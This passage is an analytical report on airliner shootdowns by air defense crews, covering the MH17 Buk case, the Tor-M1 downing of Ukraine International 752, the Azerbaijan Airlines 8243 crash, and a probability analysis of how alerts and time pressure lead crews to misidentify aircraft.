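
The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, concluded in October 2015 that a Buk warhead had exploded just above and to the left of the cockpit. It placed the launch within an area of about 320 square kilometers. The criminal investigation narrowed this to one farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) explains why the judges had no reasonable doubt about the weapon or the field.

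Some of the best evidence of which weapon was used came from the victims and the wreckage. Investigators recovered a 5.7-gram piece of metal from the body of a crew member in the cockpit. The judges recognized part of a bow-tie shape in it, and only the newer type of Buk warhead contains fragments of that shape. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, objected that the piece was too light because such fragments start out at 8.1 grams, but some weighed only 2.5 grams after a test explosion. A green lump in the groove of a cockpit window and a coiled strip of metal in the aircraft's frame also matched parts of a Buk missile. It is hard to see how anyone could have planted these pieces, though someone could have planted loose missile parts at the crash site.

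Several independent kinds of evidence point to the field. Photographers in the towns of Torez and Snizhne captured a smoke trail within minutes of the crash, and the lines of sight from their two positions cross slightly west of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images from before and after the launch show that a dark patch had appeared in a corner of the field, with tracks more than three meters wide leading to it. On the morning of the crash, separatists had talked on the phone about a Buk on its way to "Pervomaiske". Phone-mast records and videos trace its route there on a flatbed trailer. One video shows four missiles on the launcher, and another, filmed in Luhansk early the next day, shows one missing.

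A DPR fighter known as M58 was at a crossroads beside the field. He testified that he heard a tracked vehicle, saw a missile rise and then saw a TELAR with one missile missing. His estimates of times and distances changed between interviews, and the judges gave them little weight, but they believed his account of the launch.

Much of this material came from or through the SBU, Ukraine's security service, which had an obvious interest in the result. The court answered that investigators had checked it separately, and that nobody could have fabricated so much varied evidence so quickly without leaving a trace. Pulatov, the only defendant to mount a defense, accepted that the recorded calls were authentic. According to the Public Prosecution Service's *Prosecutor's reply May 16-17-18 May 2022* (2022), he claimed the talk of a Buk was a bluff to deceive the Ukrainians. This might explain the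 calls, but it does not explain the missile parts found in the cockpit.

His lawyers also suggested that a Ukrainian crew had fired at an Air India flight and hit the wrong airliner. The court found that the Air India aircraft was already far out of range. The launcher's radar would have been pointing east, so its signal could not have reached Flight 17, which was approaching from the northwest. Almaz-Antey's case for a different launch site, near Zaroshchenske, failed because the company did not explain its methods well enough for other experts to check them.

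### Why the separatists wanted a Buk

The JIT identified the launcher by 15 distinctive features. The same vehicle appears in images of a convoy of Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade that left Kursk in June 2014. Separatists collected the launcher at the border in the early hours of 17 July and returned it the next morning.

The separatists had asked for a system like the Buk since June. After they shot down a large military transport, Ukrainian pilots began to fly higher, out of reach of shoulder-fired missiles. On 16 July DPR forces shot down two Ukrainian jets, but most jets flew too high, and the forces' heavier short-range system was broken. Sergei Dubinskiy, a senior DPR commander, said that evening that a Buk was their only hope. The Joint Investigation Team's *Resultaten van het JIT MH17 onderzoek naar de bemanningsleden van de Buk-TELAR* (2023) quotes the passages of the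 written judgment that describe these events.

Igor Girkin, the DPR's defense minister, had asked for trained crews as well, because he had no time to train his own men. The court found that the launcher came with its own crew. The JIT found strong indications that President Putin had approved the supply of a heavier air defense system, but did not consider them conclusive.

### Who fired, and on whose order

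A TELAR normally carries a commander, two operators and a driver, and only the commander may launch a missile. A witness at a nearby checkpoint described four soldiers in helmets "with ears". The Public Prosecution Service (2021) linked this description to the padded headsets that TELAR crews wear.

Nobody has established who the crew members were. The Joint Investigation Team examined members of the brigade who may have been near the border at the time, and found 35 officers with the rank and position to operate a TELAR and seven other soldiers who had worked as operators or drivers. A witness gave the names of two officers second-hand, and chat messages pointed to a third, but investigators could not confirm any of the names. They found a phone number that one of the crew had used, but it was active in Ukraine only on 17 July and nobody had been tapping it. Russia refused to answer questions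 about the crew, and the team suspended its work in February 2023.

No one has established who gave the order to fire, or whether it came from outside the vehicle. In a Russian battalion, the commander of a TELAR reports to the battalion or brigade command. This crew was working for a militia in another country, and the JIT warned that whoever had formal authority over it may not have actually controlled it.

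### What the crew believed

The written judgment is more cautious about calling the shooting a mistake than the summary the judges read out in court. The judges wrote that the file contained no information about what happened inside the TELAR just before launch, so they could not determine whether the crew knew they were firing at an airliner. They considered a mistake plausible and a deliberate attack on an airliner wholly implausible. In the summary, they said the shot "must have been an error". The court's press release, *Life imprisonment for causing Flight MH17 to crash and for the murders*, states that the crew "appears to have thought" the aircraft was military.

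There are good reasons to think the crew mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. The separatists had brought in the Buk to shoot down high-flying Ukrainian jets and had nothing obvious to gain from killing airline passengers. M58 remembered that people were joyful at hitting what they thought was a military aircraft, then horrified when they realized it was an airliner. The Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* recounts that reports of the DPR shooting down a Ukrainian aircraft circulated within the first hour. But M58 was standing at a crossroads. His account and the early reports show what people outside the TELAR believed, but not what the crew saw on their screens or how sure they were.

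The prosecutors also thought that the defendants had probably not meant to hit an airliner, but argued that they should have foreseen it. The launch field lay directly under an air route, and anyone could follow the flights live on a phone. The day before, DPR fighters had told a photojournalist taking cover from an aircraft that it was civilian and that they saw such aircraft every day. Yet the Public Prosecution Service (2021) found no sign that the spotters ever reported approaching airliners to prevent mistakes.

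This is better evidence about the separatist leaders than about the crew. A crew that had crossed the border only that morning may not have known what the local fighters knew about the traffic overhead. If so, people nearby had information that could have prevented the shootdown, but nobody had taken responsibility for passing it on. Alternatively, the crew may have known about the air route and fired anyway, convinced by something on their display or by a spotter's report.

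### Whether the crew were rushed

The men on the Vincennes were in a gun battle, thought an attacker was closing on them and had only minutes to decide. Only part of that description clearly fits the Buk crew.

The crew almost certainly expected to see military aircraft. Ukrainian jets had been bombing the DPR's forces the day before, and the launcher was there that day to stop them. The crew could easily have mistaken a high-flying radar contact for a military jet, especially if they searched with their own radar and saw little of the surrounding traffic. However, they were looking for aircraft to shoot down, and there is no evidence that they believed this one was attacking them. If it had been a bomber and they had let it pass, it would probably have attacked separatist troops somewhere else.

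Time pressure is harder to judge. The District Court of The Hague held that a crew cannot fire a Buk by accident or on impulse, because the launch follows a set procedure in several stages. But this does not show that the crew had plenty of time, since Rogers' crew also had to complete a fixed sequence of steps and was badly short of time.

The launcher's range suggests that a lone crew could be rushed even when nobody is threatening them. Kyiv Post states that a TELAR can begin tracking a contact once it comes within the missiles' maximum range. An airliner at 480 knots covers 32 kilometers in a little over two minutes. A crew without earlier warning would have roughly that long to find the aircraft, decide what it was and fire. A warning from a spotter or another radar might have given them considerably longer.

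It is reasonable to suspect that the crew fired in haste, but nobody has established this, and the witness accounts do not settle it. The man at the checkpoint saw the Buk driving five or six minutes before he heard an explosion, which would mean the crew launched almost as soon as it reached its position. But the launcher had been in Snizhne, a short drive away, in the early afternoon, so the crew may have been in the area for some time and only moved at the end.

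### Why a mistake did not remove intent

In November 2022 the court convicted Girkin, Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko, who had organized the launcher's escort and guard, and sentenced them to life in prison in their absence. It found the three men guilty of murder even though none of the four defendants had fired the missile and the judges assumed that the crew had probably made an error. The court acquitted Pulatov, who knew about the launcher but had not contributed to its use and could not have stopped it.

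The judges reasoned that anyone who deploys a Buk knows it is built to destroy aircraft and that the people on board have no chance of surviving. Preparing the launcher, moving it and firing it takes many steps, so those involved had the opportunity to reflect. The judges therefore found both intent and premeditation to bring down an aircraft and kill the people in it. The crew may have misidentified the aircraft, but they still intended to destroy it.

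Soldiers may lawfully shoot down enemy military aircraft, so doing so is not normally murder, but the court held that the DPR's fighters had no such right. It found that Russia had overall control of the DPR, which made the conflict an international one. Russia denied having this control and did not accept the fighters as part of its forces, and the defendants also denied belonging to Russia's forces. In law they were civilians, with no more right to kill the crew of a Ukrainian bomber than to kill airline passengers. Shooting down an aircraft and killing its occupants would therefore have been a crime even if they had hit a military aircraft as they intended.

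The judges gave the mistake some weight at sentencing. They accepted that a military aircraft does not usually carry 298 people, and that attacking one in a war would have been less culpable than knowingly shooting down an airliner. They still thought the consequences and the defendants' attitude called for life sentences.

The prosecutors had similarly distinguished this case from earlier shootdowns. They argued that the downings of Iran Air 655, Ukraine International 752 and a Russian airliner that Ukrainian forces hit during a 2001 exercise were mistakes by authorized military personnel, and that the states involved had accepted at least some responsibility. This distinction, based on who was entitled to use the weapon and how the governments behaved afterward, is sensible when deciding whom to punish. But a militia and a regular navy can misidentify an airliner for the same reasons.

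The law may treat the crew more leniently than the men who arranged their escort. If the crew were regular Russian soldiers, they may be able to claim the immunity that the court denied the DPR's leaders. Prosecutors could still charge them with a war crime, but according to the Joint Investigation Team, prosecutors would first need to know how the crew decided to fire.

### Russia's denials and the rulings of 2025

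Russia denies that any of its Buk launchers was in eastern Ukraine. The JIT and the court both found that Russian authorities had repeatedly submitted falsified evidence. After the verdict, Russia called the trial "one of the most scandalous in the history of legal proceedings", AVweb reported.

The cases against the Russian state did not depend on identifying the crew. In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands. It found that Russia had breached Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

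On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for shooting down the airliner and for the deaths of everyone on board. The Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025) adds that the court held Russia responsible for adding to the relatives' suffering by denying its involvement and obstructing the investigations. Russia had left the European human rights convention in September 2022, but the judgment covers events before that date. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said "we consider it void", according to *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*. However, Russia appealed against the aviation ruling to the International Court of Justice in September 2025.

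## Ukraine International 752 and Azerbaijan Airlines 8243: short-range launchers on alert near airports

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit Ukraine International 752, then admitted that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects the country's political system, had shot the airliner down by mistake. This case therefore has an official account of the firing decision, which the Malaysia Airlines 17 case lacks. But nearly all of the account's information about what happened inside the launcher comes from the IRGC itself, and Iran has not let foreign investigators see the launcher's recorders.

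A US drone killed the IRGC general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad on 3 January 2020. At about 02:00 Tehran time on 8 January, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that US troops used, and its commanders expected the Americans to strike back. The IRGC put its air defenses on their highest alert and moved launchers to positions around Tehran. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, later said that the air defense network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night. Those reports were false alarms, as no American attack came.

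One of the launchers, a Tor-M1, stood at Bidkaneh, west of the capital and near an international airport that stayed open. A Tor-M1 carries its search radar, tracking radar and missiles on one tracked vehicle, usually with a crew of three or four. It has a range of 12 to 16 kilometers and can hit targets up to six kilometers high, according to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a forensic team with access to classified intelligence. Like the Buk launcher in 2014, it can find, track and fire at a contact without help from another vehicle.

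### Iran's account of the firing

*PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), from the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, sets out the sequence of errors. Iranian investigators published a final report in March 2021. The detection time below comes from the 2020 report. The times from the attempted message onward come from the final report, which puts the message and the missiles two or three seconds earlier than the 2020 report did.

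| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The launcher arrives west of Tehran |
| About 04:00 | The military takes over approval of airliner departures |
| 04:54 | The crew move the launcher 100 meters and leave it misaligned |
| 05:55 | Flight 752 receives clearance to start its engines |
| 06:07 | The crew switch the launcher from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner |
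| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to the coordination center |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The first missile explodes near the airliner |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground |

On this account, the crew moved the launcher and failed to reset its north reference, so its display showed every contact in the wrong direction. The operator saw Flight 752 as a contact approaching Tehran from the southwest. He tried to send its details to the coordination center, which was supposed to help him identify contacts and give him permission to fire. The message did not get through, and it does not appear in the center's recordings. About 20 seconds later, having had no answer, he decided that the contact was a threat and fired.

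Under IRGC procedure, an operator who could not reach the center was not allowed to fire without an order, but apparently nothing in the launcher enforced this rule.

The operator made a separate decision to fire the second missile. After the first explosion, he saw the radar contact continue along its path and fired again, 30 seconds after the first launch. Western experts told the Canadian team that crews commonly fire two missiles in quick succession and then check the result, whereas this operator seems to have checked before firing again. They also thought he could probably have stopped either missile by cutting off its guidance, though the first took only 17 seconds to reach the airliner.

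Hajizadeh said the operator had 10 seconds to decide. According to the published times, about 45 seconds passed between detection and launch, though the operator would have spent some of that time reading the display and trying to reach the center. A cruise missile flying at 480 knots covers 12 kilometers, the lower end of the Tor's range, in about 49 seconds. If the operator believed one was coming, he had good reason to think he could not wait long. Crews like his also know that an attacker usually tries to destroy the air defenses first.

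The Iranian investigators describe a chain of four errors: the misalignment, the lost message, the wrong identification and the unauthorized shot. They argue that preventing any one of these errors would have saved the airliner. They may be right, but the errors were probably not independent. The launcher was there because of the alert, which also led the operator to expect an attack and may have overloaded the communications network. The requirement to call headquarters was therefore least dependable during an alert, when operators were most likely to need it.

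### How the airliner appeared to come from the southwest

A launcher's radar measures the direction of a contact relative to the vehicle. To convert this into a compass direction, the system needs the vehicle's heading. If its stored north is wrong, the display shows every contact rotated around the launcher by the same angle.

The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran put the error at 107 degrees clockwise. When the operator detected the airliner, it was southeast of him, in the direction of the airport, at a bearing of 143 degrees clockwise from north. Adding the error gives a bearing of 250 degrees, a little south of due west.

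The airliner was flying northwest on a course of 309 degrees, but the same 107-degree error made it appear to be flying roughly northeast, on a course of 56 degrees (309 + 107 − 360). An aircraft that had just left the airport therefore looked like one approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq.

The text of the 2020 report gives the false course as 52 degrees, but its map shows 56, as Binnie (2020) pointed out in Jane's. A misalignment turns the position and the course by the same angle, so 56 is the consistent figure. The final report lowered the figure for the misalignment to 105 degrees, which would give a false position of 248 degrees and a false course of 54. These differences are too small to affect the explanation.

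Flight 752 was departing the airport, but it was getting closer to the launcher, as the operator believed. The misalignment did not create that impression, though the operator was wrong about where the aircraft had come from. An aircraft at a bearing of 143 degrees from the launcher would fly straight at it on a course of 323 degrees, and Flight 752 was 14 degrees off that course. From 12 kilometers away, it would pass the launcher at a distance of about three kilometers.

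### What the operator could still have checked

A rotated display does not change a contact's speed or height. Missile experts told the Government of Canada's team that the misalignment should not have affected how the operator perceived the airliner's climb. A cruise missile normally flies low and fairly level, and faster than an airliner that has just taken off. The airliner's speed and climb therefore gave the operator some evidence against an attack, if his equipment displayed them clearly, but the team did not know how precisely this launcher measured or displayed altitude. The main screen on such systems typically shows an unidentified object only as a symbol, which is the same for a missile and a Boeing 737.

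The airliner's transponder was working, and air traffic controllers received its replies, but the Tor's crew may not have been able to. Russian IFF sets are known to send their queries in a different radio band from the one civil transponders answer, so an airliner might not reply to them. The Canadian team could not establish whether this launcher had such a set, or whether the crew had switched it on.

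The Tor-M1 also has a television camera for tracking targets. It was still dark, so the operator might have been able to see the airliner's flashing lights, although other lights near the horizon can make them hard to pick out. Iran has not disclosed whether he looked for them.

Some crews with older equipment mark civil air routes on their displays by hand and confirm them with headquarters. On a misaligned display, these markings could mislead the crew, because an airliner on its correct route would appear outside the marked lane. An assigned sector, the wedge of sky that a crew is told to watch, could also mislead them. If the operator thought his sector faced Iraq, the airliner appeared where he expected an attack. The experts thought he might then have focused on the contact's direction and neglected the signs that it was a passenger aircraft.

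### Objections to Iran's account

The Canadian team accepted that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, but rejected his mistakes as a sufficient explanation. Its main dispute with Iran concerns the 73 minutes between the launcher's move and 06:07, when Iran claims the launcher was on standby.

Four airliners took off from the same airport in that period, at 05:00, 05:07, 05:17 and 05:39, and followed similar paths. If the launcher's radar was off, Flight 752 was the first departure its crew saw on the misaligned display. If the radar was on, the crew had already seen several airliners that seemed to come from Iraq, and they or their superiors should have noticed that something was wrong.

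The Government of Canada found the claim that the launcher was on standby hard to believe, because a crew on the highest alert would be unlikely to leave its radar off for more than an hour. It concluded that the launcher was probably operating and that its immediate command had very likely missed several chances to discover the error.

The first of these conclusions is persuasive. The second depends partly on an assumption that the operator had reported the earlier airliners to his command, as Iranian procedure required. The team also had classified information, which outsiders cannot assess. If the team is right, the operator let at least four airliners pass before he fired on Flight 752, and something must have been different about that flight. A lost link would explain this, since headquarters could have told him that the earlier contacts were harmless and then been unable to reach him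 about Flight 752. But neither Iran nor Canada has published a record of any such conversation.

The cause of the misalignment is also uncertain. A crew normally drives a Tor-M1 under its own power to move it 100 meters, and does not usually have to realign it after such a short drive. An error would be easier to explain if the crew had transported the launcher on a trailer with its power off and then failed to align it when they started it up. They might have done this when they arrived around midnight. In that case, the launcher would have been misaligned for about six hours, and nine airliners left the airport in that time before Flight 752.

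Iran's explanation for the lost message has similar gaps. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was clogged or jammed. The military prosecutor in Tehran, Gholam Abbas Torki, found no solid evidence of a cyberattack or other interference, and the Canadian team found no sign of jamming. The team thought it more likely that the network or the people answering messages were overloaded. But an overload should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not reported that it did. The team also could not confirm that the operator had tried to call.

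A working link might not have saved the airliner. If the operator had reported a contact at 250 degrees, heading northeast, staff at the coordination center would have found nothing there, because the airliner was at 143 degrees. They might have realized that the launcher was misaligned, or concluded that the operator could see a low-flying missile that their own radars had missed. If they had told him about an airliner to the southeast, he could have taken it for a different aircraft. A direct order to hold fire would still have helped, and so would a rule against firing if he got no answer, had he followed it.

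The military had approved Flight 752's engine start about 17 minutes before takeoff. By Iran's account, military coordination staff at Tehran's civil air traffic control center also received the flight's details and civil radar data. This arrangement was meant to keep air defense crews from mistaking airliners for attackers. Iran has not disclosed whether anyone passed this information to the launcher at Bidkaneh or its command. If nobody did, the approval did not protect the flight from that crew.

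These gaps largely result from how Iran defined its investigation. Its accident investigators left out military conduct, which they treated as a matter for the armed forces, although the armed forces had fired the missiles. Their report covers one operator's actions but not his training or supervision, or the rest of the crew. The Government of Canada obtained information that the operator might have been an instructor on the Tor-M1, but could not confirm it.

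Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected to the exclusion. Within hours of the crash, it had told Iran that it would appoint an expert, according to Fox and Van Themsche (2021) in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*. International rules gave that expert only limited access, because the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation even if its forces shot the aircraft down. Transport Canada's *Background Overview of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* describes Canada's efforts at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to close the gaps in these rules.

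Ukraine rejected the final report as well. Dmytro Kuleba, its foreign minister at the time, called the report a cynical attempt to hide the true causes. Ukrainian officials also objected to the Iranian investigators' criticism that the airline should have followed events on social media. The United States had issued a warning that night, but only to American carriers, and the Ukrainians replied that it could not have been part of the crew's flight briefing.

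### Which claims have independent support

Independent sources have confirmed most of what happened outside the launcher. Security cameras filmed two missiles rising about 30 seconds apart, which matches Iran's timeline. Photographs of debris show parts that closely resemble those of a Tor missile, though nobody has verified who took the photographs or exactly where. The pilot of an Iranian airliner descending toward the airport saw missiles in the air and told the control tower. The controller sounded surprised, which suggests that civil controllers did not know the military was about to fire.

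Workers with bulldozers began clearing the wreckage within hours of the crash, and foreign journalists who arrived on 10 January found most of the aircraft already gone. Investigators lost some physical evidence as a result, which made it harder to determine what each missile had done, though better-preserved wreckage could not have shown why the operator fired. The victims' families also investigated, and PS752 Justice (2023) lists the unsecured site and the delay in analyzing the flight recorders among its complaints.

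There is no comparable evidence for the misalignment, the period on standby, the attempted call or the absence of permission. Experts consulted by the Canadian team considered a 105-degree error conceivable and consistent with the weapon's specifications. Their assessment makes Iran's explanation plausible, but neither it nor the bearings in the Iranian report confirm that explanation, since anyone who knows the airliner's real path could calculate those bearings by adding 107 degrees.

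Iran has an interest in an explanation that blames one operator and clears his commanders, but the Canadian team found nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval. The team thought Iran had probably delegated the authority to fire to a lower level than usual because of the alert, but very probably not to the operator himself.

The team also found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned an attack on an airliner. Some relatives of the victims and a few Ukrainian officials have suspected one. In 2021 an Ontario judge ruled that the missile attack was intentional. Iran did not defend the lawsuit, so the judge heard no evidence from its side, and the ruling does not settle what the operator believed. A deliberate attack would be hard to explain, given that 146 of the 176 people on board had shown Iranian travel documents at the border.

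### The Iranian trial and the international cases

Iran indicted ten members of its forces but did not publish their names or the evidence against them. In April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the launcher's commander to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years, according to Iran's judiciary. The court held that the commander had fired without permission, which broadly matched the official account. Victims' families objected that the trial had spared senior officials.

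Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two cases against Iran. In July 2023 they sued at the International Court of Justice under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty that requires states to prevent and prosecute attacks on civil aircraft. In January 2024 they complained to the ICAO Council that Iran had used weapons against a civil aircraft in flight. The Council later held Russia responsible for the same kind of violation in the Malaysia Airlines case.

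Iran argued that the Council had no jurisdiction over the complaint. The Council rejected this objection in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the following month. At that point neither body had decided whether Iran had broken the treaties. Canada and its partners might obtain evidence about the firing decision through these cases, but the Council can rule on the use of weapons without determining why the operator fired.

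### Drones, fog and jamming over Grozny

The crew that fired on Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 were probably defending against drones. On the morning of 25 December 2024, the Embraer 190 was flying from Baku to Grozny, the capital of Chechnya in Russia, while Ukrainian drones were attacking the area. Grozny was foggy, and Russian forces were jamming satellite navigation, a common defense against drones.

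The pilots lost satellite navigation, could not land and decided to return to Baku. They then heard bangs, reported what they thought was a bird strike and found that the aircraft barely responded to its controls. They crossed the Caspian Sea, steering mostly by changing engine power, and crashed near Aktau.

Kazakhstan led the investigation. Its preliminary report of February 2025 described holes in the tail, foreign pieces of metal in the wreckage and a loss of the hydraulic pressure that moves the control surfaces. Birds could not have caused that damage. Later findings suggested that a warhead did, apparently from a Pantsir-S, a vehicle that carries both missiles and guns. The investigators had not published a final report by March 2026.

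Russian aviation officials first suggested a bird strike. In October 2025, at a meeting with Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten meters from the airliner. He blamed the presence of Ukrainian drones and "technical failures" in the air defense system.

Putin did not explain what had failed. Perhaps the radar or the IFF equipment gave the crew wrong information, and they aimed at the airliner believing it was a drone. In that case, the shootdown was a false alarm much like the one near Tehran. Alternatively, the crew may have correctly identified and aimed at a drone, but a fault in the missiles' guidance or fuses caused them to explode near the airliner.

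The first explanation seems more likely. A Pantsir's crew steers each missile toward a contact it has selected, so two missiles would be unlikely to explode within ten meters of an aircraft that nobody had selected, unless a drone was flying very close to it. But without data from the launcher, the second explanation remains possible.

Jamming may have made identification harder. Many airliners continuously broadcast a position calculated from satellite signals, and controllers and air defense crews can use these broadcasts to locate them. When jamming blocks the satellite signals, the broadcasts can stop or become unreliable. The airliner's transponder can still answer radar queries, and ordinary radar can still track it, so the jamming need not have hidden the airliner from everyone in Grozny.

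### The letter about an order to fire

In July 2025 the Azerbaijani news outlet Minval published material from an anonymous source, including a statement attributed to the commander of the Pantsir crew. According to the statement, he had poor communications, could not see the target because of fog, and fired after receiving an order by telephone.

Nobody has publicly verified the letter. It appeared during a bitter dispute between Azerbaijan and Russia, when people on the Azerbaijani side had reason to publicize evidence that Russian commanders had ordered the shot. The man named in it would also have had reason to claim he was following orders. Some details, such as the fog and the two missiles, fit what was already known, but a forger could have taken them from earlier reports.

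If the letter is genuine, someone above the crew shares responsibility for the shootdown, but the letter would not show what that person knew. An officer who ordered the crew to destroy "the contact" might have had a full picture of the air traffic around Grozny, or might have known only what the crew had told him.

A Russian court is now unlikely to resolve this because Russia has closed its criminal case. Aliyev said in 2025 that Azerbaijan was preparing to take Russia to international courts, but the two governments reached a settlement in April 2026. So Kazakhstan's final report is probably the best remaining chance of an official explanation, but the investigators depend on Russia for information about the launcher.

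### Warning time, communications and permission

The operator near Tehran fired about 45 seconds after detecting the airliner. No such figure is available for the crew at Grozny, but they should have had more time to respond to drones than to cruise missiles. A propeller-driven drone flying at 100 knots takes more than six minutes to cross the Pantsir's range of roughly 20 kilometers. The crew may have had much less time if they detected the contact late or thought it was about to reach its target.

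Other people had known about both airliners well before the launcher crews did. The Iranian military had approved Flight 752's departure, and Russian controllers had been talking to the pilots of Flight 8243 as they tried to land. In each case, someone could have told the crew that an airliner was nearby before they had to decide whether to fire. It is not known whether anyone tried.

Poor communications appear in both accounts, but the evidence is weak. The lost link near Tehran is Iran's own claim, and the bad connection at Grozny comes from the unverified letter. An operator who cannot reach headquarters may fire on his own judgment, as Iran claims its operator did. A crew with a poor telephone line may still receive the order to fire but miss a warning about an airliner, or be unable to describe the contact well enough for anyone to recognize it.

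If both accounts are accurate, the Iranian operator fired without the required permission, whereas the Russian commander was obeying an order. Following the rule would have saved the Ukrainian airliner. Captain Rogers also had permission in 1988, from an admiral who had no independent view of the aircraft. A requirement to ask a superior protects an airliner if the superior knows more than the crew, or if the crew hold their fire when nobody answers.

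## How expecting an attack and having little time lead to false identification

Captain Rogers and the operator near Tehran both fired before anyone had established what the contact was. Air defense crews often have to decide whether to fire without knowing, because an attacker may reach them before they can be certain. A crew has to judge how likely an attack is and how likely it must be before firing is better than waiting. Probability theory offers a fairly simple way to think about both judgments and helps separate reasonable caution from error.

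### How likely an attack has to be

Call the probability of an attack p, the loss from a false alarm F and the loss from a miss M. A crew that fires loses F if the contact is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. A crew that holds fire loses M if the contact is an attacker, so its expected loss is p × M. Firing is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

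p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the firing threshold. A crew that considers firing on an airliner and holding fire on an attacker equally bad should fire when an attack is more than 50% likely. If it considers holding fire on an attacker nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%.

M should cover only the loss that firing would prevent, since some attackers would miss anyway and others would get through despite the firing. F depends on which harmless aircraft the crew has in mind. Suppose that shooting down a real attacker would save 100 lives on average, and that the crew values all lives equally. The threshold is then 74% if the harmless possibility is an airliner with 290 people on board, but only 9% if it is a patrol plane with a crew of ten. A crew that has forgotten about airliners may therefore fire on far weaker evidence than it should.

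Lowering the threshold for firing prevents misses but causes more false alarms. Imagine 1,000 contacts, including ten attackers. Six attackers and ten harmless aircraft show strong signs of an attack. Three attackers and 90 harmless aircraft show moderate signs, and the remaining attacker looks like the other 890 harmless aircraft. A crew with a threshold of 30% fires only at the contacts with strong signs, of which 38% are attackers. It stops six attackers and shoots down ten harmless aircraft. With a threshold of 3%, the crew also fires at the contacts with moderate signs, stopping three more attackers but shooting down 90 more harmless aircraft.

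A threshold that low makes sense only if a miss is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the crew needs evidence that separates attackers from harmless aircraft more clearly, because moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other.

### What an alert does to the estimate

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability, and it is easiest to apply with odds. If one contact in 100 is an attacker, the odds that a contact is an attacker are 1 to 99 before the crew knows anything else about it. The crew then multiplies those odds by how many times more likely an attacker is to produce the evidence than a harmless aircraft is.

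Suppose a contact is heading for the ship and its pilot does not answer the radio, and that an attacker is 12 times as likely as a harmless aircraft to behave this way. If harmless aircraft outnumber attackers 99 to 1, the odds that this contact is an attacker are 12 to 99, a probability of 12 in 111, or about 11%. The contact is still probably harmless, because harmless aircraft are so common.

Now suppose the crew also receives a false military transponder reading and believes it multiplies the odds by another 10. Or suppose there is no such reading, but an alert has led the crew to start by assuming that 1 in 10 contacts is an attacker. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real crew.

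| Starting estimate | Heading and silence | Transponder reading | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | × 12 | None | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | × 12 | × 10 | 55% |
| 1 in 10 | × 12 | None | 57% |
| 1 in 10 | × 12 | × 10 | 93% |

The alert has about the same effect as the false reading. With a threshold of 50%, either is enough to make the crew fire at a contact it would otherwise have left alone.

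This gives some support to Crowe's view that the false F-14 report did not change the outcome in 1988. A crew that already expects an attack may fire without a false reading. But this depends on how sure the commander wants to be before firing. If Rogers had wanted to be 70% sure, the crew in this example would have held fire at 57% and fired at 93%.

When attackers are more common, a crew should start from a higher estimate of the chance that a contact is hostile. Iran's commanders had good reason to expect retaliation in January 2020. However, the base rate also depends on civil traffic. If a crew expects two attackers among 20 contacts, the base rate is 10%. If a nearby airport stays open and adds 180 airliners, it falls to 1%. A crew that hears about the threat but not about the airliners will start from too high an estimate.

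A crew can also count the same expectation more than once. According to Crist's endorsement of the US Department of Defense report, the officer beside Rogers admitted that he had been influenced by the warning about the 4 July weekend, the arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, an earlier F-14 that had used the same transponder code, the Iranian patrol plane and the gun battle. These were all reasons to expect an attack rather than observations of the approaching aircraft. Some overlapped, since news of the fighters' arrival could have contributed to the general sense of warning.

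### One mistaken report, heard four times

Agreement among several people is stronger evidence than one person's report only if they reached their conclusions separately. For the contact with an 11% probability of attack, one operator might report a descent. If the crew thinks such a report is four times as likely for an attacker as for other aircraft, the odds of an attack rise from 12:99 to 48:99, and the probability becomes 33%.

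Three more operators now report a descent. If each has read the altitude independently, and each report again multiplies the odds by four, the odds rise by a factor of 64 and the probability goes from 33% to 97%. If they are only repeating what they heard, the probability should stay at 33%. A captain who mistakes the repetition for confirmation will wrongly raise it to 97%.

Even careful operators are not fully independent if they read the same radar, because any fault in it would mislead them all. On the Vincennes the radar was accurate, but it was unclear whether the men who supported the report of a descent had looked for themselves. A captain who hears several people give the same report may not know how many of them have checked a display.

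### How quickly the time runs out

Crowe estimated that Iran Air 655 was closing at five to six miles a minute and that Rogers had to act before it came much closer than ten miles. The limit was meant to leave room for another shot if the first missed, and to keep the aircraft from getting close enough to launch a Maverick missile. At those speeds, a contact 30 miles away would cover the 20 miles to that limit in 3.3 to 4 minutes.

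The ten-mile limit is debatable. If an aircraft could launch a Maverick from 13 miles, the crew would have only 2.8 to 3.4 minutes. A fighter approaching at 500 knots would cover the 20 miles in 2.4 minutes. A crew that first noticed the contact 20 miles away would have at most two minutes before it reached the ten-mile limit, even at the lower speed.

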